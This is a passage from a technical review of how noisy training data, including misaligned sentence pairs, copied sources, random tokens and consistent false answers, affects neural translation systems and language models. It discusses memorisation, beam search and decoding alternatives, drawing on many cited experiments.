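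The random pairs did affect unseen German sentences that resembled the noise. Seven of the 21 sentences produced hallucinations, and BLEU against the correct translations fell from 20.59 to 12.90. Memorisation is a poor explanation, because none of the seven matched a training target. One read "the us, in particular, is not alone." The network had probably learned, more generally, that the source does not predict the translation in text of this kind. With only 21 sentences, the exact rates are very uncertain. In the English-German direction, the random pairs led to only three hallucinations.

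When many sources shared one wrong target, the model did produce memorised text for new sentences. Given an unrelated German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation, it wrote that a football player had never experienced such a victory. But here the model had learned a rule from the data, since thousands of different sources were each paired with one of 21 targets. This was the only pattern that lowered the ordinary test score, by about 0.4 points in both translation directions.

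The same difference appeared when Raunak and colleagues used the models to translate a million new English sentences into German. An automatic detector, which could flag at most 1% of the output, found 7,280 likely hallucinations from the model trained on many sources with one target, 5,009 from the model trained on random pairs, and only 12 from the model that had memorised the repeated pairs. Wrong pairs that a model could learn as isolated exceptions did the least harm to its translations of other sentences.

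Memorisation and hallucination can both increase while average quality rises. Dankers and Raunak studied distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the translations of a larger "teacher". They compared students with models of the same size trained directly on the original corpus. The students translated better on average, but among the training targets they reproduced exactly, the share they could produce from an incomplete source sentence was 57% higher. They also produced 31% more translations with phrases repeated over and over. Both problems are rare, so they are easy to miss in a test-set average.

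### Memorised errors alongside correct rules

Arithmetic makes it easier to see how a network can hold both an error and the correct rule at once, because every answer is either right or wrong. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 2%, 5% or 10% of the sums. The results were similar at all three rates, and the paper focuses on 5%.

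After 4,000 training steps, the model answered almost every sum correctly, including those whose training labels were wrong. It started to reproduce the wrong labels only after about step 5,000. By the end, it gave the wrong answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums and the right answer to nearly all sums it had not trained on.

Du and colleagues then took sums whose wrong answers the network had memorised and checked what first digit each layer would have predicted if it had been the last. One layer before the end, the prediction was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At the final layer, it was almost always the memorised digit. The network therefore often computed the correct digit before the final layer replaced it with the memorised one.

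The override involved small changes to existing neurons. For the mislabelled sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (correctly 7564), the most influential neuron had an activation of 2.07 before the model memorised the error and 0.18 afterwards. Its pattern of responses to other sums stayed largely the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activations across a whole layer, the model lost much of its ability to recall wrong answers but still answered new sums correctly.

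The same dependence on the general method appeared in a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, a model must first identify Adam's mentor. Removing information about the mentor from the network's internal state also made the model worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, even though recall should not require knowing who the mentor is.

This explains how a model can memorise errors without losing the rule, but only at low noise rates. Du and colleagues acknowledge that performance on new examples eventually collapses as noise increases.

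Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested much higher rates, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. They mainly used two-layer networks, which are not sequence models, and trained them on addition modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Networks that learn the rule develop weights that rise and fall like waves. Liu and Lu separated most of the rule from most of the memorised labels by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron.

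With 80% of the labels wrong, the network did badly on new sums, but filtering it made its answers almost perfect. It had learned the rule, but the errors it had memorised interfered with its answers. Filtering the output layer of a Transformer trained on noisy labels had a similar but weaker effect. It reduced the model's recall of the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%.

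This is good evidence that enough memorised errors can lower accuracy well beyond the memorised examples. Some of the improvement may have another cause, since the same filtering also helped networks trained on entirely correct labels. The method also requires knowing what form the rule takes, and nobody knows the equivalent for translation.

### Whether correct or wrong labels come first

The two arithmetic studies disagree about the order of learning. Du and colleagues found that networks learned the correct rule first, as Arpit and colleagues had found for images, but Liu and Lu found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the very start. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) also found that the correct patterns came first when they trained BERT to recognise named entities with up to half of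 the labels wrong. BERT learned the general patterns, hardly changed for several epochs, and only then memorised the errors. When training stopped during the middle phase, 30% noise lowered validation performance by only 0.9%.

Their explanation is that they computed every update from the whole training set. If $L_c$ and $L_n$ are the total losses on the correctly and wrongly labelled examples, and $N_n$ is the number of wrong labels, the loss on each wrong label initially falls at a rate proportional to

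$$s_n = \frac{\nabla L_n \cdot (\nabla L_c + \nabla L_n)}{N_n}$$

The rate for correct labels, $s_c$, has the same form. Liu and Lu argue that $s_n$ can be larger than $s_c$ because the wrong labels are few, so each gets a stronger push. With small batches, different wrong labels appear in each update, and the advantage of $s_n$ over $s_c$ shrinks or disappears. Du and colleagues used batches of 2,048 out of 40,000 examples.

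The small number of wrong labels can't be the whole reason. Liu and Lu report that the two gradients partly oppose each other at the start. When fewer wrong labels share that opposition, it sets each one back more. The task may explain the rest. Adding different numbers to 40 gives different answers, so no two correct examples that begin with 40 share a label, and their pushes partly cancel. A random wrong label often matches the correct answer to another sum that begins with 40, which gives it some accidental support. This would also explain why the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

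Liu and Lu saw a similar pattern on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the network matched wrong labels about as often as it would by chance. With 5% noise, it matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. A network that is wrong on 97.14% of images will match a random wrong label about one ninth as often, or 10.8% of the time. After the second epoch, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones, and the wrong-label figure was again close to chance.

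The studies also describe different stages of training. Liu and Lu's networks fitted all their training labels, right and wrong, long before they could answer new sums. Correct labels had no early advantage because the networks were memorising those too. Du and colleagues' Transformers found the rule before they memorised anything. Translation models train on small batches and improve on new sentences from early on, so the second study is probably the better guide to how they treat random errors. Judging by the plausible human errors in *NoiseBench*, though, models may not learn the rule first when errors resemble correct examples.

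### When memorising damages other answers

In the named-entity experiments, Merdjanovska and colleagues also scored three groups of test names separately: names that had appeared in training with correct labels, names that had appeared with wrong labels, and new names. When about 5% or 15% of the training labels had real errors, models did badly on the names they had seen mislabelled but about as well on new names as on correctly labelled ones. Above 30% noise, models also did worse on new names.

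Language models can lose more accuracy when they memorise new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions and answers, varying how many of the facts it could already recall. The model learned new facts slowly, so if training stopped when performance on a development set peaked, it had learned few of them and including them had almost no effect on accuracy. When the model trained only on new facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on test questions fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. A model trained on facts it could already recall well lost only half a percentage point over the same period.

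In this case memorisation seems to be the cause, because accuracy fell in step with the number of unknown facts the model learned. In a statistical model of the results, learning unknown facts reduced accuracy nearly three times as much on questions of the same types as on questions of other types.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that learning new facts damaged a language model's existing knowledge more when the new names resembled real ones. They taught the model to place invented towns in real countries. Some towns had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Learning a million facts about towns with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. Learning just as many facts about towns with random codes lowered it by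 between 0 and 4 points.

They then varied how realistic the names were, using 10,000 facts each time. The loss was 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for partly realistic names, and 10.3 for fully realistic ones. This fits the gradient calculation for inputs with shared features, in which teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. The push is proportional to how similar the network's internal representations of the two names are.

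Storing more does not have to cause this damage. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version of itself. In their main experiment, which used real facts, the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning but lost only about 2 points on old ones, compared with 15. *Memory Dial* (2026) similarly reports that increasing the pressure on language models to memorise raised their accuracy on training examples while results on unseen examples stayed stable.

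Translation models could suffer the same kind of interference, since a misaligned pair about a train shares its words with many correct pairs. But a wrong target can interfere only if the model learns it, and models seem to learn gross misalignments least of all. The facts in the language-model experiments were new to the model, whereas a misaligned pair contradicts what a translation model has already learned from other sentences. No experiment described here shows that memorising scattered wrong pairs lowers a translation model's overall quality. In the most direct test so far, removing the most memorised pairs from the English-Dutch corpus made translations worse.

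## How copied sentences take over a translation model's output

Copy noise did far more damage than any other error in the 2018 comparison. Memorisation explains this poorly, because the networks copied German sentences they had never trained on. The main rival explanation is that the network learns copying as a general behaviour and correctly assigns it a low probability, but beam search, which looks for the single most likely output, then makes it common.

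### Learning a rule and storing an example

A network has to memorize misaligned pairs one at a time, but it can reproduce every copied pair with the same procedure, by finding the next source token and outputting it. Attention already lets the network locate the relevant source word at each step, and every copied pair pushes the shared parameters in the same direction. Correct pairs also teach some copying, because names often stay the same in translation.

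Copied pairs should have counterfactual memorisation scores near zero, because a network can predict any one of them after training on the others. This remains a prediction, since Dankers and colleagues removed most such pairs before they made their map.

### Copies in standard training data

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues looked for copies in the English-German and English-French training data of the 2014 translation competition. They counted a sentence pair as a copy if at least half of all the distinct words in the two sentences appeared in both, ignoring punctuation and numbers. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs met this definition.

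They had discovered the problem by plotting the model's probability for sampled translations against their BLEU scores. For one English sentence, about the release of nine television episodes, a cluster of samples that repeated the English almost word for word had very high probability but hardly any overlap with the French reference.

The English-French network gave the first source word a low probability as the first word of the output, roughly equal to the share of copies in its training data. But after about three copied tokens, it gave the next source token a probability close to 1. This fits the training data, where a target sentence that begins with three English words is nearly always a copy, because French translations seldom begin that way.

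Ott and colleagues also trained English-German networks with known amounts of copy noise and sampled translations from them, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Counting both partial and exact copies, the samples contained about the same proportion of copies as the training data, so these networks had learned how common copying was.

Wider beams returned more copies. On English-French, copies made up 2.6% of the output with greedy search, which keeps only the likeliest token at each step, 2.9% with a beam of 5 and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The effect was much larger with artificial noise. The researchers took 270,000 pairs of English-German news commentary that contained no copies and replaced randomly chosen targets with their sources. With 1% copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam of 20. With 10%, it fell by more than half at every beam width except greedy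 search.

### Why a copy can be the likeliest output

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The probabilities are illustrative. Suppose 2% of training pairs are copies, so the first copied token has a probability of 0.02, and each later one has 0.99. The other 98% of the probability belongs to translations. At each step there are several acceptable words, and suppose the best has a probability of 0.8. For an output of $n$ tokens,

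$$P(\text{copy}) = 0.02 \times 0.99^{\,n-1}, \qquad P(\text{best translation}) = 0.98 \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

| Length in tokens | Copy | Best translation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0183 | 0.1052 |
| 18 | 0.0169 | 0.0177 |
| 19 | 0.0167 | 0.0141 |
| 30 | 0.0149 | 0.0012 |

For sentences of 19 tokens or more, the copy is the most likely single output, even though copies never account for more than 2% of the total probability. The other 98% is spread across a huge number of possible translations, while each sentence has only one exact copy. As Ott and colleagues pointed out, a network could match its training data perfectly and still rank the copy first.

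The calculation could also explain why translation quality first rose and then fell in Khayrallah and Koehn's learning curves. If the network is still learning to copy and gives each later token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the copy scores higher than the translation only in sentences of at least 33 tokens. As copying becomes more reliable, the training loss improves and the threshold drops to 19 tokens, so more sentences come out as copies. This can happen without the network memorising any particular sentence pair.

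Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a more general version of the argument. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely good outputs and $M$ equally likely bad ones, and a share $\epsilon$ of the training data is bad. Each bad output is likelier than each good one if

$$\frac{\epsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \epsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

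For copying, $M$ is 1, so with 2% of copies, the copy becomes the most likely output once a sentence has more than 49 equally likely translations. Longer and more open-ended outputs are far more vulnerable. If a scientific paper had $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and errors always came from the same ten bad texts, a noise rate of about $8 \times 10^{-30}$ would be enough to make a bad text the most likely output. Yoshida's *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes the result as a tiny amount of bad data producing a sizeable amount of bad output.

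A common correction for the tendency to favour short translations is to divide each output's log probability by its length. This does not solve the problem, because a copy is usually about as long as a translation.

Random errors behave in the opposite way. If half the training targets are unrelated sentences, a neural model spreads their share of the probability over millions of possible sentences. Each one is then very unlikely, so a search for the most likely output will usually pass over them. Scattered errors have little effect in a phrase table for a similar reason, since each has a low relative frequency.

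The number of possible outputs may also partly explain why French targets did so little harm in the 2018 experiments. A German sentence has only one exact copy, but it has about as many French translations as English ones. At the 20% noise level, the network copied most test sentences exactly but translated only 1.7% into French. The number of possible outputs does not explain the result at the 100% level, where French and English targets were equally common, so the difference in domain that Khayrallah and Koehn proposed is still needed there.

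Neural models spread probability too thinly over possible translations, so a copy can more easily become more probable than any one of them. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of French translations of the same sentence and found an expected BLEU overlap of 44.5 between two human translations, but only 28.6 between two samples from the model.

### How a wide beam reaches the copy

In the worked example, greedy search never starts a copy, because the best translation's first word has a probability of 0.98 × 0.8, or 0.784, compared with 0.02 for the first source word. Greedy search would start copying only if copies made up more than four ninths of the data, the same threshold as in the phrase-table example. Khayrallah and Koehn report that when half the targets were copies in Ott and colleagues' experiments, quality collapsed at every beam width.

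A large enough beam can keep the copy despite its low initial probability. Suppose each step of a translation offers two alternative words with a probability of 0.1 each, in addition to the best word. After two steps, the best partial translation has a probability of 0.63 and four others have 0.078 each. The copy ranks sixth with 0.0198, so a beam of 5 drops it permanently, while a beam of 20 keeps it. The copy falls to eighteenth place after eight steps, but translations lose probability at every word and the copy loses almost none, so it rises to second after nine steps and first after nineteen.

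Real probabilities are less regular, and in the experiments narrow beams returned copies too. But *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) reports the same sequence of events in a multilingual network translating between language pairs it had not been trained on. When translating French into German, the network produced French 29.4% of the time with a beam of 5 and 45.5% with a beam of 20. Nearly all of this French was copied from the source. The share of English output also rose, from 10.5% to 17.2%.

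One example lists the leading candidates for a French sentence at every step. The English candidate that was eventually chosen had a log probability of −3.58 for its first token, or a probability of about 3% if the logarithm is natural, but its score fell little after that. With a beam of 20, the English and French candidates fell out of the top five at the fourth step and ranked highest by the seventh. With a beam of 5, the English candidates tended to disappear after the early steps.

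Yang and colleagues concluded that the network was poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities did not match how often its outputs were right. That may be true for language pairs without training data, but the worked example shows that the model can output a copy even when its probabilities are accurate.

Changing only the search can remove much of the damage. Ott and colleagues discarded finished outputs that shared at least half their words with the source, and quality then fell much less as the beam widened. Yang and colleagues added a program that identifies the language of each partial output and favours those in the target language. Across twelve translation directions, the average share of output in the wrong language fell from 22.9% to 7.7%.

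Copying is only one example of this problem. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found that wide beams on three tasks favoured outputs with a very unlikely early token followed by likely ones. These outputs tended to be worse. Preventing the search from taking such unlikely early steps eliminated the decline in quality.

Empty outputs also show the pattern that the calculation predicts for copies. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find a model's likeliest output. Yoshida and colleagues applied it to a Chinese-English translation model and found that the likeliest output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. As sentences got longer, the probability of an empty output fell, but the empty output was more often the likeliest because the probability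 of each full translation fell even faster.

### Artificial and real copies

Copies in real corpora may do less damage than the artificial ones in these experiments. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) examined a widely used collection of translations between English and five other languages. In 5.8% of the pairs, the target was in the wrong language, almost always the source language. In about half of those pairs, the target was a copy of the source.

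When the network translated between language pairs it had not trained on, removing only the copies cut the share of output in the wrong language from 32.1% to 12.3% in one design and from 20.6% to 14.0% in another. For the pairs it had trained on, removing all the wrong-language targets barely changed the average BLEU score, which went from 27.2 to 27.1 in the first design. In experiments by Ott and colleagues, even 1% of artificial copies had done far more harm.

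One likely reason is that real copies often come from recognisable kinds of text, such as website menus and copyright notices. A network can learn to copy those and translate everything else, but artificial copies offer no such clue. This would also explain why greedy search returned slightly more copies than the training data contained, since a network could give copying a much higher probability for certain sentences than it does on average.

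The earlier estimate that copies caused most of the damage from the raw web crawl may therefore be too high. However, another 10% of the audited pairs had different German sentences on the two sides, which may also have encouraged German output. When Wang, Jiao and colleagues removed only pairs of this kind, wrong-language output fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in one design but only from 32.1% to 31.1% in the other.

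### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If beam search amplifies copying, a different way of choosing an output from the same network should reduce it. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this directly. Minimum Bayes risk decoding looks for the output with the lowest expected loss, where an output loses more the less it resembles the other likely outputs. The version they used draws a pool of $n$ random samples $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from the model and returns the one that is most similar to the others on average:

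$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{s_i} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(s_i, s_j)$$

The function $u$ measures similarity, for example by overlap in short sequences of characters. Suppose a pool of 100 samples contains 10 identical copies and 90 translations. If two translations have a typical similarity of 0.4 and a copy has nothing in common with a translation, each copy scores 0.10 and each translation about 0.37. A copy may well be the most likely single output, but each translation scores higher because it resembles the other translations.

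Müller and Sennrich trained Transformers on data in which between 0.1% and 50% of the targets were copies of the source sentences, then compared beam search with a beam size of 5 to minimum Bayes risk decoding with 100 samples. The two methods did about equally well when there were few copies. When about 10% of the training targets were copies, around 50% of beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% for minimum Bayes risk decoding. For Arabic-German, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored more than 10 BLEU higher than beam search when between 5% and 25% of the training pairs were copies.

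Since both methods used the same trained networks, the difference must come from decoding. Müller and Sennrich concluded that beam search is "at least partially to blame" for a weakness that researchers usually attribute to the model or its training. They acknowledged that the test was artificial, because copies are easy to remove from a corpus. Minimum Bayes risk decoding did not generally beat beam search on ordinary text, so its advantage here is that it avoids a particular kind of failure.

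The experiment extended an argument from Eikema and Aziz (2020). *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* found that random samples from translation models matched the lengths and word frequencies of real translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs matched them less closely. The models also spread their probability widely. For sentences like those in training, even 1,000 samples covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of it, depending on the language pair. The single most likely output is therefore a poor summary of what the model has learned.

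### Why phrase-based systems rarely copy

A neural decoder is unlikely to start copying the source sentence, but after a few copied tokens it is very likely to continue, because it conditions each new token on its previous output. A phrase table, by contrast, assigns the same probability to copying a phrase whether or not the system copied the previous one.

Suppose again that 2% of pairs are copies and that a sentence divides into six phrases. The phrase probability of copying all six is $0.02^6$, or about 6 in 100 billion. The probability of choosing the best translation of each is $(0.98 \times 0.8)^6$, or about 0.23. A wider search would not lead the model to choose the copy, because the copy is far less likely. The language model also makes copying less likely, since a German phrase seldom follows an English one in its training text.

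The language model connects neighbouring phrases, and in the 2018 experiment it was also trained on the copied German. It could therefore make German words more likely after other German words. But it looks back only a few words and does not use the source sentence, so it links output words much more weakly than a neural decoder does.

This explains why small amounts of copying do little harm to phrase-based systems, but not why the 2018 system still performed well when half its training pairs were copies. Tuning may be one reason.

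The gap between the phrase-based and neural systems on copy noise may also partly reflect how they chose their outputs. Khayrallah and Koehn used minimum Bayes risk decoding for the phrase-based system but do not mention it for the neural one. The results of Müller and Sennrich may not carry over, because statistical systems traditionally apply this method to a list of the decoder's best candidates instead of random samples. A fair test would apply the same decision rule to both systems.

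### Wrong-language output from language models

Large language models can have the same problem, at least when researchers search for their most likely output. Yoshida and colleagues ran the exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with 1,000 instructions. The most likely response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, and for the rest it often repeated the prompt. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions gave empty responses less often, but one of them frequently returned part of the prompt. Most language models generate text by sampling, however, so a response with a 1% probability would appear only about 1% of the time.

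Recent work on language models as translators points to other causes of wrong-language output. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined the intermediate layers of two multilingual models, Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. About 92% of the correct final answers had already appeared in an intermediate layer in another language. The models often failed to convert an answer into the target language when they supported that language poorly. This failure arises inside the network, before any search over complete outputs.

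The wording of the prompt also affects the output. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), heavily misspelled instructions made every model tested produce the requested language less often. COMET, a popular automatic quality score, did not penalise this error and could be high for a Russian translation when the user had asked for Ukrainian. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026), a prompt that asked for only the translation produced the cleanest output of the three tested. *OLA* (2026) groups wrong-language output with "language confusion", the wider tendency of language models to answer in a language the user did not want.

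Recent models also copy single words from the source. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), most of GPT-5's errors were wrong target words, missing words or source words left untranslated. None of these findings links the errors to copied pairs in the training data, so they are weak evidence about the mechanism in older translation systems.

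### Damage that copying does not explain

Misaligned pairs and scrambled source sentences also harmed the neural system more than the phrase-based one in 2018, but they lowered the neural system's score by less than 2 BLEU. Neither type of noise trains the network to copy or gives it a single wrong output that could outscore the many possible translations.

Misaligned pairs might do some harm in a related way. They teach the network that a target is sometimes unrelated to its source. A very common sentence, such as "Thank you", could then become a likely output for any long source sentence, much like the wrong targets that Raunak and colleagues paired with many sources. But shuffled pairs usually contain varied sentences, and the length correction in many decoders works against short outputs.

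Misaligned pairs might also weaken the connection between source and target, so that the network chooses less reliably among plausible words. That would hurt translations under any search method, including greedy search. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the harm from misaligned pairs at several beam widths and with minimum Bayes risk decoding, as they have done for copies. If the harm were the same in every case, search could not be the cause.

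## Noise in the training of large language models

Large language models learn from web text that contains garbled pages, spam and false statements. Random errors usually do them little harm, even at high rates. Errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm, and so can useless text that looks just like useful text.

### Random tokens in web text

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 billion tokens from web pages. To imitate garbled pages, they added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%. Part of this rise occurred because the models trained on noisy data had less real text to train on, and the difference shrank when the researchers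 compared models that had trained on the same amount of clean text. In a model with 774 million parameters, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 steps.

Their explanation is that gibberish and ordinary text do not share contexts. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and a run of random tokens practically never occurs in normal writing. If no context occurs in both, the training loss splits into two separate parts:

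$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of noise. A model with enough capacity could minimise both parts of the loss at once, by predicting ordinary text as before and spreading its probability widely after gibberish. Real models use the same parameters for both, so noise could still do harm by taking up capacity. But random tokens are nearly unpredictable, so a model gains little by giving up accuracy on ordinary text to predict them better. Ru and colleagues proved that a small enough share of noise leaves the best model unchanged, but their proof does not cover how training approaches that model.

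Two observations support the argument. The loss on the noise fell very slowly during training. The theory also predicts that more predictable noise does less harm, so the researchers trained another model with 5% noise drawn from a bell curve over the token numbers. About 2,000 of the 50,256 tokens supplied 95% of the noise. This model predicted its noise better than the model with ordinary random noise did, and it had a lower loss on clean text.

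A lower loss did not always mean better results on other tasks. Ru and colleagues froze the models and trained small classifiers on their internal representations for four text classification tasks. With the simplest classifier, the model trained on bell-curve noise averaged 69.8% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the model trained on 5% ordinary random noise, which had a higher loss. But the gap disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier (71.1% and 70.9%), and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Even 20% ordinary random noise had no clear effect on accuracy.

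The models trained with 20% noise were trained on each random sequence about 20 times and still learned little of it, so a lack of repetition does not explain why they resisted the noise. Each step processed 655,360 tokens, so 300,000 steps covered about 197 billion tokens. That is roughly 25 passes over the clean corpus, or about 20 passes over the noisy one, which was larger at about 10 billion tokens.

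### How much noise a model could memorise

A better explanation is that the noise contained far more information than the models could store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures memorisation in bits. The higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode that text. The model has memorised the text to the extent that it needs fewer bits than it would with only general knowledge of such texts.

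The researchers measured capacity by training small GPT-style models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Such sequences have no general patterns to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits of information. As the researchers added more sequences, the amount each model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

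The same figure of 3.6 bits per parameter gives a rough limit on how much noise the GPT-2 models could store. A model with 124 million parameters could hold about 0.45 billion bits. At the 5% level, the added noise came to about 420 million tokens of up to 15.6 bits each, or about 6.6 billion bits. That is about 15 times what the model could have held, even if it had stored nothing else. At the 1% level, the noise was still almost three times the limit.

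The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on what it has to store and how long it trains. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much factual knowledge models stored from invented biographies, and found 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. These lower figures make it even less likely that the GPT-2 models memorised much of their noise, especially after only about 20 exposures.

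Repetition also mattered in experiments by Morris and colleagues. They trained for a fixed number of steps, so a model saw each sequence less often when the training set was larger. With 8 million sequences, each appeared about 250 times, and one model stored 55% of what it stored from smaller sets.

On real text, models memorised more when they were larger and less when they had more training data. Current models have a lot of data for their size. One recent model with 8 billion parameters learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit per 520 tokens, so it could not have memorised the average web page, noisy or not. It could still have memorised particular texts, especially those repeated many times.

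### Random tokens inside documents

Random noise can do serious harm without being memorised. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), Zhang, Garg and colleagues trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters for less than one pass over their data. They inserted random tokens between the words of ordinary documents, whereas Ru and colleagues had put their noise at the end of the corpus. In some runs the loss rose sharply and stayed high, which they called divergence. They repeated each experiment with 20 random starting points, and no run on clean data diverged.

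Training diverged more often when the noise used fewer distinct tokens. With five noise tokens, a model with 540 million parameters diverged in none of its runs at 30% noise and in all of them at 70%. Whether those five tokens were common or rare in ordinary text made little difference. Deeper models diverged more easily, and one with 35 layers did so in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

These failures look like a problem with the training process. In the runs that diverged, the scores that attention uses to weight earlier tokens had grown unusually large. A normalisation step that limits these scores prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. Cleaning the data was still better, because noise also raised the loss on clean tokens in stable runs.

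Zhang, Garg and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to the range of tokens, since Ru and colleagues drew their random noise from the whole vocabulary. The position of the noise may matter too. Tokens inserted into a document become part of the context for the real words that follow, so the argument from separate contexts no longer applies. But position cannot fully explain the difference, because replacing words with noise also mixes the contexts, yet it caused fewer divergences than inserting noise.

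### Useful facts among junk

Accurate text can also be noise if it is useless. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with biographies of invented people, each giving facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. One eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of a limited group, whose facts the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of which appeared about once or not at all. Allen-Zhu and Li treated this second set of biographies as junk, comparable to the serial numbers of random products on web pages.

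They then measured how much the model had stored about the first group. Junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge per parameter by a factor of 20, even though the useful facts appeared in training as often as before. Longer training made up for much of the loss. With junk in the data, the model stored a third as much after 300 exposures to each useful fact as it did after 100 exposures without junk, and about three quarters as much after 1,000 exposures.

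Two variations help to explain the damage. When the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The model could learn those few facts quickly, and after that they caused little change to its parameters. In the other variation, the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what it meant. The loss with 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures, the model did as well as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could similarly help a model learn which sites contain reliable facts.

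The models learned almost nothing about the junk people, so memorised junk can't have filled their capacity. Interference is a more likely cause. Each new biography pushes the shared parameters towards another set of arbitrary facts, and nothing distinguishes an unfamiliar person who will appear 100 times from one who will never appear again. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar effect in fine-tuning, where training on invented towns damaged knowledge of real places more when the invented names looked real. A special token gives the model a way to treat the two groups of people differently.

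### False answers that follow a rule

Web text also contains false answers to questions that other pages answer correctly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained Transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another the same false rule produced every wrong answer to a given type of problem.

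The main measure was the correct answer's share of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and all the wrong ones the error program could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_N}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% with random errors, modestly above that baseline, and 48.8% with a single false rule. The second score was slightly below 50% because the wrong answers were slightly shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters scored 54% to 57% with random errors and about 50% with a false rule.

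The random errors show dilution in a neural network. The model could not predict which wrong answer would appear, so it spread its probability over about a dozen of them. It therefore ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in the corpus in 87% of comparisons, although the correct answer's overall share was only 59%. It also solved 52.8% of test problems when it chose the most likely token at each step, compared with 35.5% for a model trained on the false rule.

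These results differ from those of Du and colleagues, whose networks memorised wrong answers to sums. Each sum in their training data had only one answer, so the networks could fit it exactly. Krestnikov's models were trained on two contradictory answers to the same question and had no way to predict which one would come next.

When errors follow one rule, the model's preference depends largely on how often each answer appears. When the false rule supplied 60% of the answers, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, in 90%. Models also learned consistent errors from ordinary prose. Krestnikov gave models Wikipedia paragraphs in which, for example, "Japan" always replaced "France", mixed equally with the originals. The models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

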